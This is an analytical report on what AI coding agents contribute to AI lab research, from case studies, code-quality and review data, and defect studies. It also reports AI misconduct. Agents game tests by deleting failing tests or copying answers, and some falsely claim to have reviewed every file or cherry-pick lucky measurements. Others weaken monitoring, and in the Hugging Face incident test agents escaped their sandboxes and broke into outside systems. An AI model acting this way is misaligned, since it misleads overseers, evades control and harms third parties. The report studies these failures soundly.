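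Missed failures can quickly use up the time an agent saves. Suppose the researcher overlooks one failure in ten, and each one later takes 20 hours to trace, on top of the time to redo the task. At a 46% success rate, 5.4% of all tasks are overlooked failures, and tracing them adds an average of 1.08 hours per task. The most time the researcher can spend briefing the agent and checking its work on a three-hour task without losing time overall then falls from an hour and 23 minutes to 18 minutes. A check that short would probably miss more than one failure in ten.

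## Case reports from inside the labs

The labs have published several accounts of single projects. Unlike a success rate, these accounts can show what an agent did, what people had set up beforehand, and how anyone knew that the result was right. Most come from the people who ran the project or from their employer.

### Faults with a clear symptom

In one live emergency, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude traced the crashes to a debugging flag by changing one setting at a time, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

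The crash came back with the flag and disappeared with the fix, which leaves little doubt about the cause. Claude could also rule out wrong guesses easily. If changing a setting made no difference, it could try the next one.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about 1,000 working days, or a little over a day per fix, which is believable for bugs in other people's code.

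But nobody was going to spend four years on these errors, and Anthropic describes the project as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. A person with limited time would have started with the most frequent errors. If ten bugs caused 90% of the errors, for example, fixing those ten would have taken about two and a half weeks, and the other 790 fixes would have removed only the remaining 10%.

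The project's value also depends on the initial error rate, but Anthropic gives only the ratio. Customers would notice a thousandfold reduction if one request in 100 had been failing, but would hardly notice it if the rate had been one in a million.

### Making existing code faster

An early case came from Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that searches for better versions of a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

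1. A programmer writes instructions for the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs.
2. The system picks earlier versions from a database and has language models change them.
3. It compiles the new versions and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It adds the best correct versions to the database and repeats the cycle.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used in training its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out a mathematical operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large grids of numbers. The kernel has to cut the grids into smaller tiles, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no details of the hardware and relied on measured running times. The rule it found for cutting the grids made the kernel 23% faster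 on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

Those two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. But 1% of a very expensive training run is a lot of money. Google DeepMind also reports that the method cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

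A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The agent had also helped find better cache eviction rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. In July 2026, Google made it available to all of its cloud customers, who still have to provide a baseline algorithm and their goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). A year of regular use is better evidence that the agent is useful than the first announcement was, since engineers tend to drop tools that work only once.

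OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, helped make itself cheaper to run. Sol rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses to serve the model to customers. These rewrites and Sol's other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%.

Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so correct guesses yield several tokens per pass instead of one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It also started and monitored the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%.

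OpenAI said Sol rewrote the kernels "autonomously", but a day later its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) placed the same work "within a human-led process". Both can be true if people chose the targets and the checks while Sol wrote and tested the code. OpenAI doesn't say how many engineers took part or how often they intervened. The second post also announced that prices would fall by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, two cheaper models. A 20% saving on serving costs can't explain an 80% price cut, and OpenAI attributes the cuts to years of improvements across its systems.

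Kernels are hard to check because computers round decimal numbers. Two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different answers, so a checker has to distinguish harmless rounding from a real bug. OpenAI has invested heavily in tools for checking Sol's kernels, including an open-source program called FpSan. The company also verifies that changes improve the whole serving system, not only an isolated benchmark.

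This success is consistent with OpenAI's later finding that agents completed only 25% of their inference and serving tasks without help, because a lab with a good automatic check can run an agent many times on the same kernel and keep the best result. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Much serving code has no such check, so somebody would have to read all ten attempts.

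### Starting from an empty repository

The next two projects started with no existing code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first, in which an OpenAI team built a software product without writing any code by hand. The first code dates from late August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

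Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. Whenever it failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex build it. They enabled Codex to start the application, click through it, read its logs, and record videos of a bug before and after the repair. They also set strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and enforced them with automatic checks. Agents did almost all the code review.

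The code still got messier, because Codex copied the patterns it found, including the bad ones. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It couldn't keep up, so it wrote its preferences into the codebase as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in less than a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The reported rate of 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day implies an average of about four engineers, or 20 months of one person's work. By that estimate, writing the million lines by hand would have taken one person 200 months, at 5,000 lines a month. An engineer could plausibly write that much, but a human team might not have needed a million lines. If 300,000 lines would have done the same job, the team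 was only about three times as fast as it would have been writing by hand at that rate.

Lopopolo warns that the results depend on how the team set up this codebase and may not carry over to projects without a similar investment. The team also doesn't know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

In the second project, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, with no agent in charge. Each claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for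 three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around the agents. The tests had to print very little so they wouldn't fill the context window. They also needed a fast option that ran only a small sample, because an agent left alone would spend hours on testing. When new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added stricter checks on each change.

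The agents needed help when they reached the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, not to be confused with the chip kernels above). Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, a widely used existing compiler. A new test compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then didn't work, the bug was somewhere in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so the agent could give half of them back to GCC and try again. For a selection of 1,000 files, about ten rounds of halving would narrow the problem to one file. Each agent could start from a different selection, so they could work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two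 particular files together, and finding those took another technique.

Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining problems and only partly succeeded. One step in starting Linux on x86 processors requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The programs the agents' compiler produces are also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

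Outsiders can check this case more easily than the others because Anthropic released the code and its full history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the well-known C compiler Clang, compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and called that remarkable. Lattner found nothing new in the design. Several choices seemed intended to pass tests, and Lattner concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs very different from those in its test suite. The compiler's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this.

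### Sessions that fell short

Anthropic has also published examples of failures. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it uses several of them to explain why the model wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

In one session, a user asked a model for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to another type of chip. The user caught four factual errors, including one in the central argument, which didn't apply to the models the company runs. The user then asked for a triple-check, which turned up four more mistakes, including a function that didn't exist. Later in the session, the model reported that a training run had finished, but the user noticed that it had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed so far.

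In another session, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers about whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. It could have settled the question with a single request, but it sent one only when the user suggested a test. Both of its explanations for the relevant code were wrong.

In a third case, the user wanted some code to run faster. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The code typically took about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a 7.473-microsecond run as a new best. Anthropic puts that run about two standard deviations below the typical time. If the measurements followed a bell curve, three or four of the 160 would be at least that low by chance, so the record is not evidence that the code had improved.

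In each session, the model could have got better information by looking up the facts, reading the run's progress correctly, sending the request, or using the typical time instead of the best one. AlphaEvolve does not leave this to the model, because its evaluator scores every new version automatically. Carlini's stricter checks did something similar for the compiler. An agent's ability to test its work is therefore less useful if testing is optional or if the agent can choose which measurement to report.

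### What the successes have in common

Humans set the goal in every successful case. They chose which kernel to speed up and which class of errors to remove, and Carlini decided that the agents should write a compiler. Humans also came up with most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, although Infobae reports that one idea for GPT-6.2 Astra worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

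The second common feature is a fast and trustworthy check, which often depends on having something that already works. A new kernel must give the same answers as the old one, and a repaired training job must run as it did before the upgrade. Existing code gives the agent both a starting point and a standard of correctness. The compiler started from an empty repository, but the agents could check it against established test suites and, later, GCC.

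OpenAI's product had no comparable reference. Codex could test whether a button worked, but it had no existing program to show how the code should be organised. That may be why the team spent so many Fridays cleaning up. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Lattner's view that AI coding works best where success is clear and verifiable, and that a new idea has no test suite yet. The large gains on Anthropic's training-code speedup test also fit, because that test has a set goal, working code and an automatic check.

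Building a way to check the agents' work can be a big part of the job. Carlini's agents needed little help with writing compiler code, but they couldn't compile Linux until a person thought of comparing their work with GCC's. A lab that wants to automate a new kind of work may therefore need a lot of human effort before the agents save any.

### Selection in published cases

A single success is enough to show that agents can write a compiler that builds Linux. Carlini also gave the task to earlier models, which makes the case more informative than most. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The ability was therefore new in early 2026.

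These reports don't show how often agents succeed, because companies choose which projects to write about. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform finished one task a day, an outcome that happens once in 10,000 tasks would occur three times a day. A lab could therefore publish many impressive, true stories even if its agents usually failed. Anthropic also selected the failures in the system card from internal reports of problems.

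In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated.

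Companies can drop a claim's qualifications when they repeat it. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) repeats an earlier measurement of Sol's 20% saving but omits the phrase about a human-led process. The post does say that people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge results.

Labs may keep some of their most important successes secret for commercial reasons. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company redacted much of METR's assessment because revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Published cases could therefore understate how useful agents are, as well as overstate it.

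The cases also don't establish how long the work would have taken a person. The two to three days for the crash, the four years for the API errors and the tenfold saving at OpenAI are all estimates, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. METR's 2025 trial showed that even experienced developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Anthropic could test the four-year estimate by picking 20 of the 800 bugs at random and timing engineers as they fix them in the old code without AI. If the estimate is right, the 20 fixes would take about 25 working days.

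## Code quality and the burden of review

Before a change joins a shared codebase, someone other than its author usually reads it, a practice called code review. The reviewer looks for bugs and security holes, and judges whether the next engineer will be able to follow the code. When people wrote all code by hand, reading a change was much quicker than writing it, so reviewers could keep up.

Suppose an engineer spends an hour a day reviewing 100 lines of colleagues' code, which allows 36 seconds a line. If those colleagues merge eight times as much code as before, as the typical Anthropic engineer did in the second quarter of 2026, the same hour allows 4.5 seconds a line. Reviewing at the old pace would take a full eight-hour day. Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck.

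The shortage of review time may be milder than it appears, because some of the extra code is low-stakes and needs only a glance. But the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to read it. The engineer who directed the agent may have read only its summary, without thinking about every line as they would when writing by hand.

A team that falls behind on review can let changes wait, read them less carefully, or merge them unread. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review. The person who started the agent, or someone else, probably read some of these without leaving a comment.

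### Anthropic's verdict on Claude's code

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company cites Claude's rising success rate and how rarely staff now correct it. Its evidence that other engineers can understand and build on the code is staff opinion. Many employees believe that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, but the company's article says there isn't full consensus. A highlighted sentence in the article omits this disagreement and states as fact that the two are equal.

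These engineers have to extend Claude's code every day, so their opinion carries some weight. But people can miss gradual changes in how they work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI assistants. The AI users wrote substantially more code and also deleted significantly more. In a separate survey, 62 professionals said that AI had made them more productive but had barely changed the quality of their code or how often they edited it. The logs don't prove the respondents wrong, because the survey covered different people and deleting code can be a sign of care.

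Anthropic could get stronger evidence by hiding who wrote each change in a sample, as METR did in its study of maintainers, and then timing the engineers who next work on that code. Borg and colleagues' randomised trial of maintainability was reassuring, but it predates the widespread use of agents.

The number of bugs can grow with output even if code quality stays the same. A team that merges 10,000 lines a week, with one serious bug per 10,000 lines, adds one serious bug a week. At eight times the output and the same bug rate, it adds eight. To get back to one, either the code must have an eighth as many bugs per line or reviewers must catch seven of the eight.

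### The automated reviewer

Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code too. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can merge. To test the reviewer, the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them before they reached customers.

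Any of these bugs that the reviewer catches is a gain, because each had already got past its author and every check in place at the time. But catching a third isn't enough to offset an eightfold rise in output. If bugs of this kind grew in proportion to the code, more than five times as many as before would still get through.

The test also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Suppose 30 of 10,000 changes contain a bug that later causes an incident, and the reviewer catches ten. If it also flags 5% of the harmless changes, engineers get about 500 false alarms, and only about one warning in 50 is right. If it flags 0.5% of them, one warning in six is right. The retrospective result depends on somebody acting on every true warning, but engineers who see mostly false alarms will start to dismiss warnings, including the true ones.

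The sample includes only bugs that caused a visible incident and were later traced. It leaves out undiscovered bugs and faults in research code that never disrupted the website, which the reviewer could be much better or much worse at catching. The test also seems to have used mostly human-written code, since Anthropic says that Claude is catching mistakes that some of the world's best engineers missed. If so, the results may not show how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

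### Work that looks finished

According to TechRadar, agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks complete can still need heavy correction. Their weak points include software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

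METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes, because its test coverage, formatting or general quality was poor.

Stronger models can produce much more of this code before anyone looks at it. The programmer Armin Ronacher had GPT-6 Astra and its subagents work for 35 hours on a new variant of the Python language. The run used about 4 billion tokens and produced a lot of code, but in Ronacher's view nothing of value. Ronacher has since had the same problems using Astra for ordinary programming, and suspects that training rewards the model heavily for succeeding at long tasks. This is one person's experience with a very ambitious project. Still, 35 hours of plausible code can take days to read, whereas a user loses only ten minutes if an agent stops with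 an error after ten minutes.

### Defects in public projects

Outsiders can't inspect the labs' code, but they can follow what happens to agents' changes in public projects. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or reject. Two studies from September 2026 use AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests, and cover changes from December 2024 to July 2025.

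Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged changes later needed repair. Among agents' merged pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix touching the same file within 30 days. Such a fix doesn't necessarily mean the original change was faulty, so human annotators and a language model checked the pairs, and only 4.5% turned out to be direct repairs. Over a period when both groups were active, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a direct repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

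In absolute terms, the difference is about 13 extra repairs per 1,000 merged changes. The same agent wrote about 70% of the repairs to its own changes and people wrote 27%, though these counts don't show who noticed each bug.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked instead for reverts, where a project undoes a change. The two measures rank the agents very differently:

| Author | Repaired within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) |
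|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Codex has the highest repair rate and the lowest revert rate, possibly because a project that repairs a change quickly has no need to undo it. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 projects that agents had also worked on, but the agents' revert rates include changes from about 2,000 other projects. If those other projects rarely revert anything, Codex would look better than it is. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes to the same file, so some may have undone somebody else's work. The repair study is the stronger evidence that agents' changes needed more fixing, because it compared agents and people within the same projects.

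The evidence on security is more favourable to agents. Kraishan searched the added code for risky patterns, such as a password typed directly into a program, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was far more code to search. A match also isn't necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use.

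Companies that sell checking tools report worse results. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that AI-generated code had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code across 470 pull requests. Curtail, which sells testing software, ran more than 2,000 trials with 88 models. According to ChannelNews' *Curtail : "Les agents de programmation basés sur l'IA endommagent du code*, an agent fixing a bug typically changed about four other things it hadn't been asked to touch. Curtail also says that agents tend to write new code instead of reusing existing functions. If several copies of a function contain the same mistake, someone has to find and fix it in each one.

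Agents' changes also tend to be easier ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) sorted 9,428 agent pull requests by topic and found that documentation, dependency updates, and tests were the most common. That makes agents look better in any comparison with people that doesn't account for the type of task. The kinds of change that maintainers were least likely to merge included model evaluation and connections to language models, which are closer to an AI lab's work. Merge rates for these least-merged kinds fell to about 60% or lower in at least one quarter, while rates for documentation and build settings mostly stayed above 80%.

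A rejected pull request still takes up a reviewer's time, and the agent isn't always at fault. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found a clear agent failure in only 35.7% of the rejections they studied. Other pull requests may be rejected because, for example, someone else has already solved the problem.

The agents in these studies are well over a year old, so current models probably make fewer mistakes. But a lab that merges eight times as many changes would need far fewer faults per change to keep its total number of repairs constant.

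### Errors that don't stop the program

Repairs and reverts cover only faults that somebody noticed. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs from silent bugs, which make a program behave wrongly without raising an error. No general test can catch every silent bug, because the correct result depends on what the code is meant to do.

Machine-learning code is especially prone to them. For example, suppose a script tests a spam filter on 1,000 messages, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are spam. By mistake, it stores the filter's answers as a column and the correct labels as a row. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, accepts this and compares every answer with every label, making a million comparisons instead of 1,000. A perfect filter gives 900 "harmless" and 100 "spam" answers, so the number of matches is

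900 × 900 + 100 × 100 = 820,000

and its score is 82%. A useless filter that calls every message harmless scores 90%. Both numbers look plausible, and a researcher who trusted them would throw away the better filter.

*torchtest2* (2026) lists a bug of this kind among 28 PyTorch problems from an earlier collection. Thirteen of the 28 stopped the program with an error, nine were silent, and six were questions rather than bugs. Another collection contained 18 silent training errors, bringing the total to 27 silent bugs. Of these, 21 were outside the model, where a tool that checks the model before training couldn't find them. In one, the code shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so they no longer matched. In another, the training loop never cleared the gradients from the previous step, so old ones kept adding to new ones.

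Expert teams make these mistakes too. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs from the history of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two software packages for training large models across many chips. It then found three more in the latest stable versions, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, which run trained models. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored lower on benchmarks. A researcher could easily blame a lower score on the model instead of the software running it.

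Training metrics can look healthy even when the code is wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a wrong ratio in the code for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The training loss still fell, the reward rose and the benchmark results stayed stable. Finding the mistake required comparing the code with the intended formula or checking the ratio token by token.

None of these counts compares agents with people, and people probably wrote much of the faulty code. The counts matter for agents because an agent corrects itself mainly by reading error messages and failed tests, and a silent bug produces neither. Agents also make it easy to run more experiments. If 5% of experiments contain a silent error, a researcher who runs three a week gets a misleading result about every seven weeks. At 30 a week, that rises to three every two weeks, with less time to look into each result.

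Comparing new code with a trusted older program can reveal such errors. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects in which agents updated scientific software. In one, the team rebuilt STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome, and ran both versions on 10,000 fragments from yeast. For one type of data, the results agreed 99.815% of the time, leaving about 18 differences per 10,000 for someone to explain. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so the researchers shifted much of their effort from writing code to verifying it.

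### When one model writes and reviews

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. This works better for some kinds of mistakes than others. If an agent renames a setting in four files but misses a fifth because its context window was nearly full, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty window could easily catch the omission. But if the first copy writes code that wrongly assumes a library function returns sorted results, the second copy may well make the same error and approve the code, because it learned from the same training data.

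A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a change contains 100 bugs and each of two reviewers independently catches 60% of them, about 16 bugs remain. If both miss the same 40, the second review adds nothing. Two copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, and testing them on human-written code can't establish where.

An agent may also skip part of the review. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false claims as in runs where they opened every file.

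Using subagents increased the number of files covered but didn't make the reports honest. A harness can record which files an agent opens, so a lab could automatically reject any approval based on an incomplete reading. This would catch the simplest failure while taking almost no human time, though it wouldn't show whether the agent understood the files.

Models can find real faults in their own work without fixing them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the Princeton-led study answered self-reviews only with caveats, even though those reviews had raised many of the problems that human experts later found. A lab that relies on automated review therefore also needs a person or another agent to check that each fault is fixed before the change merges.

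Using models from different companies to write and review code should reduce shared mistakes. In one of the eight scientific projects, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from one machine-learning library to another. They probably still share some mistakes, because both were trained on much of the same public code.

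## Cheating, unauthorised actions and their cost to research

Coding agents sometimes do things the user didn't want, such as deleting a failing test and reporting that every test passes. An ordinary bug, by contrast, is usually a failed attempt at what the user asked for. In a lab, unwanted actions like these can give researchers a false result. In 2026 they also led OpenAI to halt some of its training.

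### Why training can reward cheating

Agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. Suppose a model is training to fix a broken postage calculator. The scoring program runs the calculator on ten parcels, which the model can see in a test file, and checks the prices. The model can fix the formula, or it can write a program that looks up those ten parcels in a list. Both versions pass, so training makes both more likely, although the second can't price any other parcel.

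An easy shortcut can spread fast. Say that 1% of attempts use the list and pass 90% of the time, while the other 99% try to repair the formula and pass 20% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each new round of attempts has the same mix as the attempts that passed in the round before. The odds that an attempt uses the list then grow 4.5-fold per round (0.9 divided by 0.2), so after n rounds they are

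(1/99) × 4.5^n

After four rounds, about 81% of attempts use the list. The model tries a real repair much less often than it did at the start, even though the overall pass rate has risen from 21% to 76%.

Researchers call this reward hacking. A lab could prevent it here by using new parcels for every attempt, but only if someone thought of the shortcut first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent instead obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

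### Cheating rates in tests

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published cheating rates for several AI models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

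Gray Swan warns that even low cheating rates add up because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If one researcher's agents had 50 such chances a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about twice in a working week and Fable 5.2 about twice a day.

The number of opportunities to cheat in real lab work is hard to estimate. A scenario that tests for cheating has to contain one, but many lab tasks may offer none worth taking, while long and difficult tasks may offer several. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. If nobody had caught it, a success rate of 50% on such tasks would have included at least 8 percentage points of cheating.

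Cheating rates also vary between tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, where the next model cheated 39% of the time, but four OpenAI models cheated less than it did on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different versions of OpenAI's models. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the wording of lab staff's requests could also affect the rates.

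Evaluators also miss some cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly cautions that its figures show what its tool detected, not how often any model cheats.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Outside testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, though this seems to refer to a version earlier than GPT-6.2. If GPT-6.2 can also recognise tests and cheats less when it does, it would cheat more often in ordinary work than in tests.

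Records of real work largely avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of severe misbehaviour. In a public collection, agents seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8% of sessions, and weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In one session, the agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the set. In sessions from Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

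The reason for the gap is unclear, since the users and their tasks differed. Lab staff are probably more like Transluce's researchers than the average public user, which suggests a low rate, but labs also give their agents longer and harder tasks. A low score on Gray Swan's test is therefore good evidence that a developer has reduced some known kinds of cheating, but much weaker evidence about how often its agents cheat when its own staff use them.

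### What Anthropic's monitors block

Anthropic has published figures on its own monitoring. Mint reports that in August 2026 an automatic monitor checked every action by the company's agents before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system examines agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers.

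A monitor may block harmless actions. For example, it might stop an agent from deleting its own temporary files because the command resembles one that deletes somebody's data. If the agent tries the same command five times, that one mistake could add five to the count of blocked actions. The count also leaves out harmful actions that the monitor allows.

Suppose 1,000 of a billion decisions would have done real harm, and the monitor stopped 900 of them. More than 20,000 of the month's blocks would then be false alarms. The number of blocks would be the same if every block was correct and the monitor missed another 20,000 harmful actions. People could estimate the share of false alarms by checking a random sample of blocked actions. Misses are harder to find because in the first case only one allowed action in ten million is harmful, so even a large sample would probably contain none.

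The rate also looks small because it is per decision, and most decisions are routine steps such as opening a file. If a session has 1,000 decisions and blocks occur at random, about 2% of sessions will contain at least one block. That is close to the rates Zhang found in public sessions, although a block is very different from a severe case of misbehaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the agents its staff used and on its most advanced training runs, and didn't monitor all of its other runs that involved tools, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

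In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they reached the internet, exchanged messages and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

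The first signs had appeared two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, and on 26 May an agent gained access to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this behaviour in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage caused by agents in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs.

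Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an internal security alert, found the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

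The agents reached five customer datasets, one database and some internal credentials, among other things. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign that an unauthorised software change had shipped. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (The New Indian Express) reports that about 700 agents took part in the break-in and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its own customers' data.

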